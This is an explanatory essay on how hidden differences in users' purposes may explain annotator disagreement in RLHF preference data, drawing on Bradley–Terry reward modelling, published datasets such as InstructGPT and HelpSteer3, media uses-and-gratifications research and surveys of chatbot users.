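# Hidden differences in user purpose as a source of disagreement in preference data

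## How preference data is collected, and where a user's purpose is lost

Preference data records which responses from an AI model people prefer. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers then train the model to give more responses of the kind that annotators chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is one of several stages in training assistants such as ChatGPT. Annotators who judge the same pair often disagree. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put the typical rate of agreement between two annotators at about 65%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

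Some of this disagreement may arise because the judges had different purposes in mind and nobody recorded them. A purpose is what a person wants a response for on a given occasion. For example, one person might type "How does a mortgage work?" two minutes before a meeting and need only a line saying that it is a loan for buying property, and that the lender can take the property if the borrower stops paying. Another might type the same words because she is about to buy a house and needs to know about deposits, fixed and variable rates, fees and missed payments. The one-line answer suits the first person but is close to useless to the buyer. Media researchers have described something similar since the 1940s, when they began asking what different listeners got out of the same radio programme.

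### From a prompt to a trained assistant

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly.

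OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is old but unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to prompts, which came mostly from its customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this step produced many more comparisons.

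A reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write *r*(A) for the score of response A and *r*(B) for the score of response B. Then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training starts from the choices people made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each choice as a sample from the preferences of a whole population. That description fits the arithmetic, which converts a split among judges into a probability and the probability into a gap between two scores.

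In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scores the answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point.

Suppose half the judges of the mortgage question have the meeting in mind and favour the one-line answer by two points, while the other half have the house purchase in mind and favour the long answer by two points. Each response wins half the time, so the fitted scores are equal. The reward model would reach the same scores if the judges couldn't tell the responses apart and picked at random. The strong, opposite preferences cancel out, and the data doesn't record the purposes behind them.

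This matters most for the qualities that RLHF mainly shapes. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, unlike the newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. The house buyer and the person with the meeting would disagree about length, depth and format.

### Where the purpose drops out

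The person who typed the mortgage question had no particular reason to explain why she was asking. Pitis and colleagues formally model a user who starts with an "intent" (roughly what purpose means here) and picks a prompt that only partly specifies it. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, scores depend on the intent and the response, but an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the response.

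An annotator then has to guess the user's purpose. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Contractors would have no reason to skip the mortgage question, since what it asks is clear. The team acknowledged that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer meant. They also stopped asking contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how people would use it. The same worry seems to apply, with lower stakes, to asking whether a response is helpful.

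What counts as a good guess depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own preferences from annotators who supply evidence of what they or their community prefer, and places InstructGPT's annotators in the first group. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Even so, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Unscreened contractors agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so the screening did not clearly increase agreement.

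Annotation instructions can also set a default purpose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, in which more than 6,400 annotators judged responses to prompts that strangers had typed into chatbots. Annotators were told to mark down a highly technical answer if a more accessible one was possible, and to lean towards the shorter response in a tie. These rules are sensible for an average reader but may not suit someone in a special situation, such as the house buyer. Annotators also had to set aside requests for financial advice, so her obvious next question, whether to take a fixed rate, would probably never have entered the dataset.

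Wang and colleagues filtered the judgments after collecting them. Three to five people had compared each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and the researchers kept the three judgments closest to each other. If those three were still more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something. Suppose five annotators judge the mortgage pair, and three imagine the meeting while two imagine the house purchase. The filter would remove the two judgments and leave three that all favor the short answer. The dataset's very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) was measured after this filtering, so it doesn't show how much the annotators initially disagreed.

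One remedy is to have the person who wrote the prompt choose between the responses, and companies do this. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to her own question and lets her pick one. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But a record in the kind of dataset they describe contains only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. The house buyer knows why she chose the long answer, but the record doesn't include her reason.

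Cai and Li worry more about carelessness, but their correction for it can easily mistake a user's purpose for noise. They pair a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and estimate each user's attentiveness from how often she picks the stronger model's response, assuming that attentive users all do so at the same average rate. If a user always wants a one-line answer and the weaker model happens to be terse, she might read both responses and choose the terse one every time. Her estimated attentiveness would then be near zero, and the filter would remove her choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account where the assumption fails, but two people with different purposes can type the same prompt.

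There is a reasonable case against letting people judge responses to their own prompts, since they may reward responses that flatter them or agree with them. Lambert raises this concern and traces it to the researcher John Schulman. An outside annotator is less exposed to flattery but knows less about what the answer was for, and it isn't clear that any way of collecting the data avoids both problems. Developers now use AI models for part of this work, in proportions that Lambert says are unknown for the latest assistants, but a model that sees only the prompt also has to infer the purpose, as an annotator does.

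Sometimes the two responses are too alike for a user's choice to reveal their purpose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) found that four responses drawn from a model in the usual way often included none that expressed traditional values, even though some people would have preferred one. That finding concerns values, but the same problem applies to purpose. If both answers to the mortgage question are three tidy paragraphs, neither the person with the meeting nor the buyer can show what they wanted by choosing between them.

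It is hard to say how common each of these losses is inside the large AI companies. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found that Google's reports on its Gemini models described the choice of prompts only vaguely and gave no figure for the amount of human preference data.

### Other reasons why judges disagree

Differences in purpose are one of several possible explanations for disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, different criteria in different parts of a dataset, and irrationality. One published taxonomy of disagreement has ten categories. Five alternative explanations matter most for the question of purpose.

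Taste is a preference for one kind of response that a person keeps across purposes. Someone who finds long answers tiresome will pick the short mortgage answer even while buying a house. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, which taste and purpose could explain equally well. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. So it made little difference which group did the judging, but this is weak evidence about stable differences between people, because individual tastes could easily average out within a group.

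People who want a response for the same purpose can still disagree about it because of their moral and cultural values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Among people who want comfort, some would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences of this sort within every country. Values probably divide people less on a question about mortgages, although a Muslim buyer who avoids interest-bearing loans would reasonably want a different answer.

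Wording can be ambiguous even when the purpose is fixed. Two house buyers could read "work" in the mortgage question differently, one as the arithmetic of repayment and the other as the legal arrangement that lets a lender take the house. Instructions to annotators can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They class this as a measurement problem to be fixed with better instructions. But it is hard to separate from differences in purpose, since an annotator who imagines a buyer will naturally take "helpful" to mean actionable.

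An annotator may also make an error, such as missing a false statement about repossession in the last paragraph of the long answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' reading and found that they tend to skip the later part of responses, especially those they reject. At least in that dataset, people who read less did not disagree more.

The last alternative explanation for disagreement is that annotators sometimes choose at random. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion and changed them when interviewed again. Preference data seems to have the same problem. In their analysis, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People disagree more about harm than about how good an explanation is, so the figure may not apply to prompts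 like the one about mortgages.

Asking the same people to judge the same pair of answers again should help separate random choices from persistent disagreement. But persistent disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than purpose. A real effect of purpose can also look like noise, because an annotator who has to invent a purpose may imagine preparing for a meeting the first time and buying a house the second. Users who judge answers to their own questions don't have to invent a purpose, which is one reason to keep evidence about them separate from evidence about annotators.

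### Four predictions

Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen that makes the hypothesis easier to test. Sen called a value judgment basic if it is "supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances", and non-basic otherwise. The judgment that a correct account of mortgages is better than a false one is close to basic. The judgment that the one-line account is better than the long one is non-basic, because learning about the house purchase would overturn it. Pitis and colleagues argue that many comparisons in preference data, perhaps most, ask for non-basic judgments, but they don't count them. The circumstances they have in mind also go well beyond purpose, and include the user's education, whether she is a doctor, and where she lives. A doctor and a patient may need different answers even when they are making the same decision.

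If unrecorded purposes cause a substantial part of the disagreement, four things should follow.

1. Disagreement should gather on underspecified prompts, meaning prompts that fit several purposes or readings which call for different responses. Judges should split over the mortgage question and mostly agree about 15% of 240. This is weak evidence alone, because open-ended prompts also leave more room for taste.

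2. Disagreement should shrink when researchers state the purpose. Tell every annotator about the meeting, and most should choose the one-line answer. Almost any extra instruction might produce some agreement, however, so a good experiment also needs a comparison group that gets extra text with no purpose in it.

3. The same person should reverse a choice when the purpose changes. Taste cannot easily explain a reversal, since the person and her tastes have stayed the same. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of such cases. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition, and the better opening changes with the assignment. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the cases so that the preference would flip, so the dataset demonstrates that reversals are possible and leaves open how often ordinary prompts allow them.

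4. Models given the purpose should predict people's choices better than models given only the prompt. The purpose has to come from somewhere other than the choice itself. Pitis and colleagues note the extreme case, in which the added context simply names the preferred response: prediction becomes perfect, and all the difficulty moves into working out the context.

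## Surveys of media audiences: one programme, several uses

The most direct way to learn someone's purpose without inferring it from her choice is to ask her. Media researchers have done this since the 1940s, in a tradition called uses and gratifications research. A gratification is the satisfaction a person seeks or gets from using a medium, such as company from a radio serial or a topic of conversation from a newspaper. These researchers wanted to know how people used the mass media, while many others studied the media's effects on people.

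### Radio serials, a newspaper strike and television quizzes

At least twenty million American women regularly listened to daytime radio serials in the early 1940s, and many people thought these women were more isolated than others. The psychologist Herta Herzog checked this in a chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944). She compared listeners with non-listeners in four surveys, the largest covering 5,325 women in Iowa. The Iowa groups did not differ significantly in how often they went to church or social gatherings. Listeners were also about as likely as other women to say they worried more than most (15% against 14%). They had less schooling on average and liked radio more in general, but neither difference shows what they got out of the serials.

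The chapter draws on 100 intensive interviews that Herzog first described in 1941. Some listeners used the serials for emotional release. They enjoyed the chance to cry, or felt better for knowing that other people had troubles too. Others used them for wishful thinking. One woman, whose husband was chronically ill, listened to *Vic and Sade* and pretended that the funny episodes were happening to the two of them. Listeners also used the serials for advice, which few people had suspected.

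Herzog tested the finding about advice on a larger scale. In the summer of 1942, interviewers asked some 2,500 serial listeners in Iowa whether the programmes helped them to deal better with problems in their everyday lives. Of these, 41% said yes and 28% said no. The rest had never thought about it that way, didn't know or wouldn't answer. About 150 case studies in New York and Pittsburgh gave some idea of what listeners meant by "help", and the help was sometimes slight. One woman valued a story about a heroine who suddenly came into money because it taught her how to manage a fortune, though she never expected to have one.

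Three of the women in the chapter had views on *The Goldbergs*, a serial about a Jewish family. It was a favourite of one woman whose daughter had run away to marry and whose husband stayed away five nights a week. Herzog thought that she enjoyed it as a picture of the family life she lacked. Another used it as instruction. Mr Goldberg comes home scolding but never means it, so when her own husband started to shout, she called him Mr Goldberg. The third woman refused to listen because the characters were Jews. Two women therefore made the same choice for different purposes, while the third chose differently because of prejudice, not a different purpose. Someone who saw only the three choices could not have known either fact.

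On 30 June 1945, deliverymen for eight New York newspapers began a 17-day strike. At the end of the first week, Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research began interviewing 60 people in Manhattan about what they missed, on the theory that people notice what a thing is for when they have to do without it. In *What "Missing the Newspaper" Means*, Berelson (1949) offered the results as hypotheses, which seems right because the sample was small and unusually well educated.

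Almost everyone told the interviewers that reading newspapers was very important, mainly because newspapers inform and educate. But when the interviewers asked which stories they missed following, almost half could not name one, and only about a third named serious news. Much of what people missed was more ordinary, such as radio and cinema listings or, for shoppers, the advertisements. Some read the paper to forget their own worries, some to keep up in conversation, and a few because the gossip columnists had come to feel like acquaintances. Others apparently just wanted something to read, and got out old magazines. At least half of those interviewed mentioned habit.

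However, a newspaper contains many different things. Someone who buys it for the stock prices and someone who buys it for the comics hardly read the same text, so their different uses don't show that one text can serve both purposes. Television quizzes are a better example, because everyone who watches a quiz sees the same programme.

Denis McQuail, Jay Blumler and Joseph Brown published a study of quiz viewers in 1972. According to a 1994 summary by Daniel Chandler of Aberystwyth University, the viewers' reasons for watching fell into four clusters. Some people watched to rate themselves, some to have a basis for talking with others, some for excitement and some because they found quizzes educational. These reasons partly followed the viewers' circumstances. Most of those who watched to rate themselves were working-class people living in council houses, and those who watched mainly because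 they found quizzes educational had left school at the minimum age. People who used quizzes for conversation tended to have many acquaintances in the neighbourhood. The three researchers also proposed four general uses for the media: diversion, personal relationships, personal identity, and surveillance, which meant keeping track of what is going on in the world.

*Uses and Gratifications Research* (Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch, 1973) lists matching one's wits against others among the functions that researchers had already found for radio quizzes in the 1940s. The self-rating cluster is therefore probably not an accident of one questionnaire.

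Alan Rubin's 1984 study of television divides viewing differently, by how deliberate it is. In instrumental viewing, people look for particular content to meet a need, such as a need for information. Ritualized viewing is more passive and comes from habit, or from a wish to relax or pass the time. Taneja and Viswanathan (2014) report that Cooper and Tang found both kinds of motive helped explain how long people watched television, but ritualized motives explained more. Much viewing may therefore have no purpose that would favour one programme over another.

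### From lists to a theory

Katz and colleagues criticised the early studies because each produced its own list of uses, and the lists were hard to build on. Researchers in the 1940s had asked open-ended questions and sorted the answers under labels, but had largely ignored how common each answer was, where the needs behind it came from, and how the different uses related to one another. Herzog's question in Iowa is a partial exception, since she counted the women who said that serials helped them.

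Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch wanted to study the whole process, which they described as a chain. People's social and psychological circumstances create needs. The needs lead them to expect certain things from the media and from other sources, and so to use some media more than others. This use satisfies some of the needs and also has other consequences, most of them perhaps unintended. In 1974 they set out five assumptions behind this kind of research, which Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory* reproduces. In paraphrase:

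1. Audiences are active, in the sense that much of their media use has a goal.
2. It is largely the audience member who connects a need with a particular medium or programme.
3. The media compete with other ways of satisfying the same needs.
4. People know their own reasons well enough for researchers to learn many of the goals of media use by asking.
5. Researchers should suspend judgment about the cultural value of a programme while they find out what it means to its audience.

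The second assumption fits a person who types her own question into a chatbot much better than it fits an annotator. *On the Use of the Mass Media for Important Things* (1973) provides some evidence for the third. Katz, Gurevitch and Haas found that close relationships, holidays and other cultural activities often did more than the mass media to satisfy people's needs. They also found that television was the least specialized medium, serving many different personal and political needs, so it is hard to tell which need a viewer has just from her switching it on. Learning people's purposes by asking them depends most on the fourth assumption, which Berelson's interviews had already given some reason to doubt.

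### Gratifications sought and obtained

People don't always get what they want from a programme, so in the 1980s Philip Palmgreen and J. D. Rayburn distinguished between the gratifications people seek and those they obtain. In their data, a gratification sought was generally much more closely related to the same gratification obtained than to the other gratifications obtained. This suggests that people can tell their reasons apart when they fill in a questionnaire, although some may only have been trying to give consistent answers.

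To explain what people seek, Palmgreen and Rayburn borrowed an expectancy-value formula from psychology:

$$GS_i = b_i \, e_i$$

Here *GS* stands for a gratification sought, and *i* picks out one gratification, such as learning something. The belief *b* is how likely the person thinks it is that the programme will provide it. The evaluation *e* is how good or bad she thinks that would be. Adding up the products over all the gratifications gives her overall inclination towards the programme:

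$$\sum_i GS_i = \sum_i b_i \, e_i$$

Suppose Ann and Ben each care about two things, learning and excitement. Ann gives learning a value of 3 and excitement a value of 1, and Ben does the reverse. They agree on how likely each of three programmes is to provide learning and excitement, on a scale from 0 (certain not to) to 1 (certain to).

| Programme | Belief that it will teach them something | Belief that it will be exciting | Ann's total | Ben's total |
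|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Documentary | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Repeat of an old comedy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ann's total for the quiz is 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.8, and Ben's is also 2.8. If they can watch either the quiz or the comedy, both choose the quiz, by the same margin. If they can watch either the quiz or the documentary, Ann chooses the documentary and Ben chooses the quiz. A researcher who offered them only the quiz and the comedy would have concluded that they want the same thing.

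The gratifications people obtain then change their beliefs. If the quiz teaches Ann nothing, she will lower her 0.7 and may watch something else next week. Palmgreen and colleagues found in 1985 that gratifications obtained were strongly related to people's beliefs about what a medium offered but unrelated to how much they valued it, roughly as this account predicts.

The distinction also shows a limit of preference data. A user who picks between two answers about mortgages has read both, but she hasn't yet been to her meeting or bought her house. Her choice mostly records what she expects an answer to do for her, and no data is collected later, when she finds out whether it did.

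### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long doubted that people can report why they use the media. Chandler points out that viewers may not know why they chose a programme, that the reasons they can put into words may be the least important, and that they may repeat reasons they have heard from others. Berelson's readers seem to have repeated what they had heard when they praised the newspaper for keeping them informed. Nearly a third of Herzog's listeners in Iowa had no clear answer when interviewers asked whether the serials helped them.

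*Media Uses and Gratifications* (2012), an Oxford lecture by Blumler with a response by McQuail, returned to this question. The abstract describes the measurement of gratifications as "remarkably easy and productive when undertaken properly", though ease doesn't guarantee accuracy. The methods of the early studies provide a better answer. Berelson could see the gap between what readers said and what they missed because his interviewers followed a general question with a specific one. Herzog's interviewers had instructions to collect complete, concrete examples of advice and not to settle for a general statement that the serials had helped. Researchers can also check whether the reasons people give predict anything else about them. Jack McLeod and Lee Becker did this with political effects in a chapter of *The Uses of mass communications* (1974), edited by Blumler and Katz.

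Asking annotators for their reasons is likely to run into the same problem. "It was more accurate" is the kind of answer a conscientious judge is supposed to give, much as "it keeps me informed" was for a newspaper reader in 1945. Asking annotators which sentence they would have used, and for what, might well get a more informative answer.

Critics have also called the theory's explanations circular. A researcher notices that someone watches exciting programmes, infers that he needs excitement, and then gives that need as the reason he watches. David Swanson complained in 1977 that researchers in the tradition used their main concepts too loosely, which confused their explanations. Klapper (1963) had already treated lists of uses as only a first step towards an explanation.

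Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a need separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The expectancy-value formula helps somewhat, because a researcher can ask Ann how much she values learning before offering her any programme. If the formula then predicts that she will choose the documentary, her choice can show that the prediction was wrong. It couldn't do so if the researcher had inferred her values from that same choice. Likewise, preference data can't test a guess about users' purposes if the guess came from the same data.

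Philip Elliott also criticised the approach in the same 1974 collection, and offered what he called a sociological alternative. He thought that researchers treated needs as states of individual minds and lost sight of the society that produced them. Chandler makes a similar criticism and cites David Morley, who accepted that individuals interpret programmes differently but stressed that people in similar social positions share ways of interpreting them. The criticism is also political, because people who assume that everyone always gets some gratification from whatever is on can easily become complacent about what broadcasters offer.

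This criticism fits some of the work better than the rest. Katz and colleagues discussed five ways that social circumstances can create needs people bring to the media, for example by producing tensions that media use relieves or problems that call for information. McQuail, Blumler and Brown reported the class and schooling of their quiz viewers. A 1980 survey, *Family Communication Patterns and the Social Uses of Television*, compared people from families that stress harmony with people from families that encourage the independent expression of ideas, and treated the family home as a major influence on how individuals use television. But Elliott's point still matters for preference data. If people in different social positions tend to have different purposes, a difference between two groups of annotators might come from their purposes, their values or both, and knowing their age and income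 won't be enough to tell which.

Habit is probably the hardest problem for a theory about active audiences. Chandler cites evidence that people often use the media habitually and unselectively, and half of Berelson's readers said this of themselves. One of them, a waiter, went out of his way to read political columnists with whom he strongly disagreed, which Berelson saw as a kind of compulsion. Defenders of the theory came to treat activity as a matter of degree, with Rubin's ritualized viewing at the passive end. This is a reasonable revision, but it means accepting that some choices have little purpose behind them. The same is presumably true of some choices in preference datasets, such as those of a tired annotator who always picks the answer with bullet points. A better prompt would not have revealed a purpose behind those choices.

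Later reviewers mostly wanted to repair the approach rather than abandon it. In 2000, Thomas Ruggiero reviewed many of these criticisms and argued that the internet made the theory more relevant, because users of interactive media have to make more choices than television viewers do. S. Shyam Sundar and Anthony Limperos argued in 2013 that researchers kept applying old lists of gratifications to new media and so missed new gratifications. In their view, the features of a technology can create some of its users' needs. Someone might not know that she wanted a table comparing fixed and variable rates until a chatbot gave her one. If so, a purpose the user states before seeing the answer will sometimes be incomplete.

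### What carries over to preference data

Audience researchers usually studied people who had made the same choice, and found that they had made it for different reasons. Disagreements in preference data are between people who made different choices. Herzog and her successors therefore give good reason to think that people bring different purposes to the same material, but they did not show that these purposes make people disagree.

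Two judges with different purposes tend to disagree only when those purposes favour different responses. Someone with a meeting in two minutes and someone buying a house would both choose a short, correct account of mortgages over a short one that gets repossession wrong. In a dataset full of such pairs, judges would agree often even if their purposes had little in common, so high agreement is weak evidence that they wanted the same thing.

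Hidden differences of this kind do no harm on the pair where they are hidden, because the reward model learns that the winning response was better and both judges would agree. They cause trouble when the model has to score something new. A model trained only on Ann and Ben's choices between the quiz and the comedy would learn to score the quiz higher, but it would have no way to determine whether they chose it for the learning or the excitement. It would therefore have no sound basis for scoring the documentary, on which Ann and Ben disagree.

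Disagreement doesn't prove that purposes differ, either. The woman who wouldn't listen to *The Goldbergs* is one counterexample, and habit can also cause people to disagree. Goodhardt (1975), in *The Television Audience*, points out that what people watch can also depend on the rival channels, the rest of the family and the time of day. This makes viewing a poor measure of how much a programme appeals to someone. Preference data is better in this respect, since a judge sees two responses side by side and nobody else controls the choice.

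The figures from these surveys don't apply to preference data. The 41% of serial listeners who felt helped were radio listeners in Iowa in 1942. Even a perfect count of the purposes behind a set of prompts would not be enough to work out what share of the disagreement they cause, because that also depends on which responses people had to choose between. The surveys' method is more worth borrowing. They asked people in concrete terms how they used something, and researchers have since used the same approach with chatbot users.

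### Persons and occasions

Most of this research leaves unclear whether a use belongs to a person or to an occasion. McQuail, Blumler and Brown were describing a kind of viewer when they found that viewers with little schooling watched quizzes for their educational appeal. Herzog's results on advice also describe kinds of listener. Among listeners with only a grammar-school education who said they worried more than other women, 52% felt that serials helped them, compared with 34% of college-educated listeners who said they worried less.

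An 18-point gap is substantial but leaves a lot unexplained. Even in the group most inclined to find the serials helpful, barely half said yes. Some of the remaining variation must come from lasting differences between people that Herzog didn't measure, and some may come from what was happening in a listener's life that month, but her survey can't separate the two.

Other evidence suggests that people's purposes vary with the occasion. Chandler mentions work by the psychologist Dolf Zillmann, who found that boredom leads people to choose exciting programmes and stress leads them to choose relaxing ones. The same person can be bored one evening and stressed another. Giles (1985), who taught film studies, thought that enjoyment depends on the viewer's mood as much as on the programme. Berelson allowed for differences both between people and between occasions when he wrote that "different people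 read different parts of the newspaper for different reasons at different times".

If Ann's evaluations in the formula are 3 for learning and 1 for excitement every evening of the year, they are better described as a taste than as a purpose. If she has these evaluations the evening before an exam and reverses them on a Friday night, then on Friday she will choose as Ben does because her purpose has changed, even though she is the same person. The woman with the sick husband is a case in between. She probably listened to *Vic and Sade* for the same reason for months, because her situation lasted that long.

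Questionnaires tend to hide how much one person's reasons vary, since researchers usually ask each person once, and ask for her usual reasons. Her answer is therefore already an average over many evenings. To measure the variation within people, researchers would have to question the same person on many occasions, preferably soon after each choice. The result matters for AI assistants because a developer could learn a lasting difference between users once and store it in a profile, but a profile based on the two-minute meeting will be wrong when the same person comes back to buy a house.

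## Surveys and usage logs from chatbots and other online services

OpenAI gave people little guidance on what ChatGPT was for when it released the chatbot in November 2022, so the first users had to find their own purposes. Two months later, Skjuve, Brandtzaeg and Følstad surveyed some of them for *Why do people use ChatGPT?* (2024), using an approach from uses and gratifications research. They recruited 283 people online, mostly in Britain, and excluded 86, most of whom had barely used ChatGPT or had confused it with something else. The remaining 197 explained in a few sentences why they used it, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

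| Motivation | Share of users | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 55% | Finding information quickly, drafting text, writing code |
| Novelty | 51% | Seeing what the technology can do |
| Fun | 21% | Getting amusing replies, sometimes to share with friends |
| Creative work | 18% | Ideas for stories, scripts or blog posts |
| Learning | 17% | Having a difficult subject explained simply |
| Social interaction and support | 9% | Conversation, relief from loneliness |

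The shares add up to more than 100% because most answers fitted more than one theme. Novelty probably ranks so high because of when these people answered, since most had used ChatGPT 20 times or fewer.

Some of these motivations would clearly favour different responses to the same prompt. A few people liked ChatGPT because its summaries saved them from reading several sources. Others used it to understand their coursework. If someone from each group asked how compound interest works, the first would want the result and the second the steps. But the researchers asked why people used ChatGPT in general, so someone who mentioned both productivity and learning might have had either purpose, or both, when asking a particular question.

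Where people use a chatbot may give a rough clue to their purpose. In *Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment*, Scherr, Cao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,096 chatbot users in mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, Germany and the United States. Respondents reported what they thought chatbots offered, such as anonymity, emotional support or help with code, and whether they used them at home, at work, at school, in public or while commuting. In all five places, what people thought chatbots offered helped to predict where they used them. A developer can sometimes tell that a user is at work, but it is much harder to tell whether she is doing her job or looking for a house.

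### Sorting users into profiles

A list of motivations shows how common each one is, but not which ones go together in the same person. Latent profile analysis is a statistical method for finding that out. It starts from people's scores on several questions and assumes that the population contains a fixed number of hidden groups, called profiles, each with its own typical scores. In a common version, the probability density of a person's scores *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ is

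$$p(x_1, \dots, x_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} N(x_j;\, \mu_{kj},\, \sigma_j^2)$$

Here *K* is the number of profiles and *π*ₖ is the share of people in profile *k*. *N* is a bell curve with variance *σ*ⱼ², centred on *μ*ₖⱼ, the average score that people in profile *k* give to question *j*. The product means that, within a profile, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict her answer to another. Researchers fit the model by finding the shares and averages that make the observed scores most probable. They repeat this with different numbers of profiles and compare the results, usually with a penalty for each extra profile.

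Suppose there are two equally common profiles. The first profile's members give productivity an average rating of 6 out of 7 and fun a 2, while the second's give productivity a 3 and fun a 5. Within each profile, each rating follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who rates productivity 5 has an 82% chance of belonging to the first profile. If she also rates fun 5, the chance drops to about 5%. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each profile, and researchers usually assign her to the likeliest one.

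Researchers have begun to use the method on chatbot users. Gugushvili, Brandtzaeg and Skjuve applied it to 782 users in 2026. A pilot study applied it to 490 university students' reports of how much they relied on ChatGPT for different tasks, and found five profiles. The largest group, 38% of the students, relied on ChatGPT little for any task. Another 23% had it draft or write their assignments, 17% used it mainly to find and summarise material, and 12% used it for planning, quizzes and feedback on their work. The remaining 10% relied on it heavily for every task.

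Two students with different profiles could easily disagree about the same pair of responses. If both paste in an essay question, the one who delegates assignments will want a finished essay, while the one who asks for feedback may prefer an outline with some questions. This may seem to suggest that a developer should find out each user's profile and train on it.

But these profiles average over occasions, as the questionnaires about television did. A student who wants feedback on Monday and a finished essay on Thursday gets only one profile. A profile may also predict someone's choices well because it reflects a lasting taste.

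### Whether people want different answers for different purposes

A more direct approach is to ask people what kind of answer they want for each purpose. In *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 411 people, 297 of whom answered in Chinese and 114 in English. They divided chatbot use into seven purposes, such as finding information, solving specialist problems, getting advice and leisure, and asked whether people wanted detailed or concise answers, factual or creative ones, and professional knowledge or common sense for each.

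The answers varied a lot by purpose. Fewer than 40% of respondents wanted detailed responses for leisure, and fewer than 40% preferred factual responses to creative ones when asking for advice, working on a text, looking for ideas or using the chatbot for leisure. Specialist problems and use through a programming interface were the only purposes for which a majority in both languages preferred professional knowledge. Since each person could answer for several purposes, this variation is hard to explain by taste alone.

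Some of the survey's results are less informative than they look, because people who have just read the words "seek creativity" will naturally say they want something creative. The result about length is more useful because nothing in the word "leisure" implies a short answer. Still, people were describing responses they imagined, and they might choose differently between two real ones. The survey also spread mainly through the social media contacts of graduate students and professors, so its percentages are a poor guide to users in general.

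Between 55% and 56% of people also thought it would help if the chatbot adapted to them personally for creative ideas, advice and leisure, but only 22% thought so for specialist problems. This suggests that taste matters more for some purposes than for others. Two people looking for a film to watch, for example, have the same purpose but may want very different films.

### What PRISM participants asked for

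*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both people's general preferences and their judgments of real responses. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The most popular uses they reported in the survey were overviews for research (49%) and professional work (37%). They also rated how important it was that a model be, for example, factual, creative, fluent or in line with their values.

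In each conversation, a participant wrote her own opening prompt and received up to four responses from different models. She rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model she had rated highest. At the end, she rated how much each of the qualities from the survey had mattered to her choice and described what an ideal conversation would have been like.

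Kirk and colleagues could therefore compare what people said they wanted in general with the reasons they gave for particular choices. The two correlated only weakly. This could be because people want different things on different occasions, but there are other possible explanations. Participants gave mostly high ratings to the reasons for their choices, which left less variation to correlate with their general preferences. Kirk and colleagues also mention the models, the conversations and the design of the task as possible causes.

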